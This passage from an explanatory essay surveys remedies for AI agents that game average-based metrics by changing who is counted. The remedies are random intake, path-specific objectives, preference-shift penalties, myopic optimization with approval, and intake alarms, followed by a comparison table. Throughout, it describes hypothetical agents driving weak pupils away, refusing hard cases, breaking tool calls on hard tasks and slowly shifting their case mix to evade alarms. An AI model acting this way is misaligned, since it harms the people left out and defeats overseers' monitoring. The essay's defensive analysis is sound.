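A company could limit the loss by assigning only a tenth of its cases at random, scoring the agent on those alone, and matching the rest however it liked. The random cases would also provide data on people the agent would otherwise refuse. But a score based on a tenth as many cases is about three times as noisy. The agent also must not be able to tell which cases count, or it may handle them better than the rest.

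Another option is to let someone else decide who gets in, as job centres did for Britain's Work Programme. This works only if the people who control intake have no stake in the metric and the agent can't influence them. A manager whose bonus depends on the average may make the same choices the agent would have made. A company can withhold from an AI agent the power to admit or schedule people, but then it can't use the agent's information about who would benefit most from its help.

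None of this stops an agent from driving cases away after intake. A tutoring agent that receives a random class can still set exercises that make its weak pupils quit.

### Giving no credit for a changed population

A developer can keep the metric and change which of the agent's effects on it the agent learns from. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) draw the agent's situation as a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from the agent's action, through the parts of the world the action affects, to the agent's reward. The agent can have an incentive to control a part of the world only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that part to its reward.

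The tutoring agent's exercises affect the average mark by changing what pupils know and which pupils are enrolled. A *path-specific objective* counts only the first effect. The developer estimates who would have been enrolled if the agent had taken some default action, and scores the actual exercises as if those pupils were the ones enrolled.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that strong pupils average 70 and weak ones 40 with ordinary exercises, or 64 overall. Hard exercises raise the strong pupils' average to 71 and make the weak pupils leave, so the observed average is 71. Had the weak pupils stayed, they would have averaged 30. The path-specific score for hard exercises is therefore 0.8 × 71 + 0.2 × 30 = 62.8, which is below 64, so the agent scores higher with ordinary exercises.

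The most principled way for the developer to choose the default is to simulate a trusted policy, such as ordinary teaching, and see who would have remained. A rougher method is to use a rule for how enrolment normally changes, and the simplest is to assume that it doesn't change. This last method resembles a fixed cohort, but it needs an estimate of how leavers would have scored if they had stayed, whereas a fixed cohort uses their actual scores after leaving.

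Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth 1, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long one, because it gets no credit for moving the person. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path. Similarly, a tutoring agent could adapt its lessons when pupils leave for other reasons, without having an incentive to make them leave.

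They also tested the method on the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, giving the program no credit for changing readers' interests. By the end of training, interests had shifted less than under ordinary training, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. But they let the program gain by changing how often each type of reader returned, because they considered it acceptable to build loyalty through good service, and loyalty changed about as much as under ordinary training. The experiment therefore supports the general method but did not test it on who stays and who leaves.

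The method requires a lot of causal knowledge. The developer has to draw the diagram, observe the relevant parts of the world and estimate what would have happened under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone generally can't reveal such effects over more than one step. A developer can calculate them in a simulation, but needs further assumptions to estimate them for real people.

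Removing the incentive to change the population doesn't prevent changes that occur as side effects. Even a program that chose articles at random changed simulated readers' interests somewhat, because they became more interested in whatever they saw. Likewise, if the exercises that best teach strong pupils also discourage weak ones, the weak ones may still leave. The agent also gets no credit for persuading them to stay, so the developer loses that benefit along with the harm.

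### Penalties for changing the population

A developer can instead penalise the agent for causing an unwanted shift. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose this for changes in users' tastes. They train a model on past interactions to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender before anyone deploys it. They then compare this prediction with a "safe shift", such as how tastes would develop if the recommendations were random, and penalise the difference.

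In a simulation, they trained one recommender by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement, another for immediate engagement and a third with the penalty. By their measure of unwanted shifts, the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the short-term one, which was 40% worse than the penalised one. The learned model predicted changes in taste almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules. Real users might be much harder to predict, especially under a recommender unlike any in the past data.

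Applied to enrolment, the idea might give the tutoring agent the reward

average mark − λ × (percentage points by which weak pupils' share falls below its expected level).

In the example, driving out all the weak pupils raises the average from 64 to 71 and lowers their share by 20 points. If λ is above 0.35, the penalty exceeds the gain in the average. Unlike a path-specific objective, the penalty also gives the agent a reason to prevent accidental departures.

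The developer must still predict the expected share, and a wrong prediction could penalise the agent for losing pupils who were leaving anyway. The agent might then avoid advising anyone to switch courses, even when switching would help. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so their method will penalise some harmless policies. If the penalty uses recorded categories, the agent may also replace the hardest pupils recorded as "weak" with easier ones in the same category, as private plans could look for the cheapest cancer patients.

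### Shorter horizons with human approval

A myopic learner has no reason to drive out pupils for a later gain, but it also won't use teaching methods that are useful and slow to work. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a compromise in which the agent optimizes only its reward at the current step, but that reward includes an overseer's approval, which can reflect what the overseer expects to happen later.

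The paper proves that such an agent has an incentive to control only the current state and rewards when it chooses an action, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent also has an incentive to control later states and rewards. The developer therefore doesn't need a causal model of how pupils leave, but the overseer must understand enough to approve slow exercises that will help next term and reject those that will make pupils quit.

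This gives up some of what Silver and Sutton hope to gain from long-term rewards, since the agent has no reason to pursue a delayed benefit that its overseer doesn't recognise. The agent can also still use tricks that raise its score immediately, such as refusing weak applicants or breaking tool calls on hard tasks. And a developer who keeps whichever version scores best after a month may restore a longer horizon.

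### Alarms on who comes in and who leaves

A company can track how many hard cases its agent receives, refuses and loses, and investigate when the numbers change. In the ward example, one in five patients is normally hard, so a group of 85 would usually include about 17 hard patients, plus or minus four. The ward that refused 15 hard patients treated only five, which is more than three standard deviations below 17, so tracking these counts would almost certainly reveal the problem.

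A small ward is harder to check. If it has 16 easy patients and four hard ones and refuses three of the hard ones, it treats one hard patient out of 17. Chance would usually give about two to five, so a count of one is low but not rare. An agent can also escape notice by reducing its hard cases slowly if the company updates the expected number every year.

An alarm for changes in the mix of cases is simple to set up because it needs only a record of which cases are hard, not a causal model. However, it doesn't show why the mix changed. It also doesn't discourage useful referrals, as long as someone investigates before punishing the agent. If the company trains the agent to avoid setting off the alarm, the agent may learn to keep the recorded mix steady while choosing easier cases within each category.

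These remedies have different weaknesses, so a company may need more than one. For example, a lottery controls who enters the population, and a fixed cohort ensures that people who leave still count toward the score.

| Remedy | Selection | Exclusion | Relocation | Passive departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cohort | Works if the list includes people the agent refuses | Works if someone traces the leavers | Catches sold plants but misses shifted production | Works if someone traces the leavers |
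| Default score or participation rule | Works only if refused cases count as missing | Works beyond any allowance | No effect | Works only if leavers stay on the register |
| Total successes instead of an average | Fails when places are limited | Works unless an easier case fills the place | No effect, since emissions are already a total | Works unless an easier case fills the place |
| Wider boundary | Works if it covers refused cases | Works if it covers removed cases | Works up to the new boundary | Works if it covers leavers |
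| Risk adjustment | Covers recorded difficulty only | Covers recorded difficulty only | No effect | Covers recorded difficulty only |
| Random assignment or separate intake | Works if the agent can't influence intake | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Path-specific objective | Removes the incentive if the causal model is right | Removes the incentive if the causal model is right | Removes the incentive if the causal model is right | Departures can continue as a side effect |
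| Shift penalty | Covers recorded shifts only | Covers recorded shifts only | Works only if it covers sources outside the boundary | Works for departures the model predicts |
| Shorter horizon | No effect when refusal pays at once | No effect when removal pays at once | No effect when moving pays at once | Removes the reward for later gains, but accidents continue |
| Alarm on intake and departures | Detects recorded changes | Detects recorded changes | Misses it unless someone tracks output too | Detects recorded changes |
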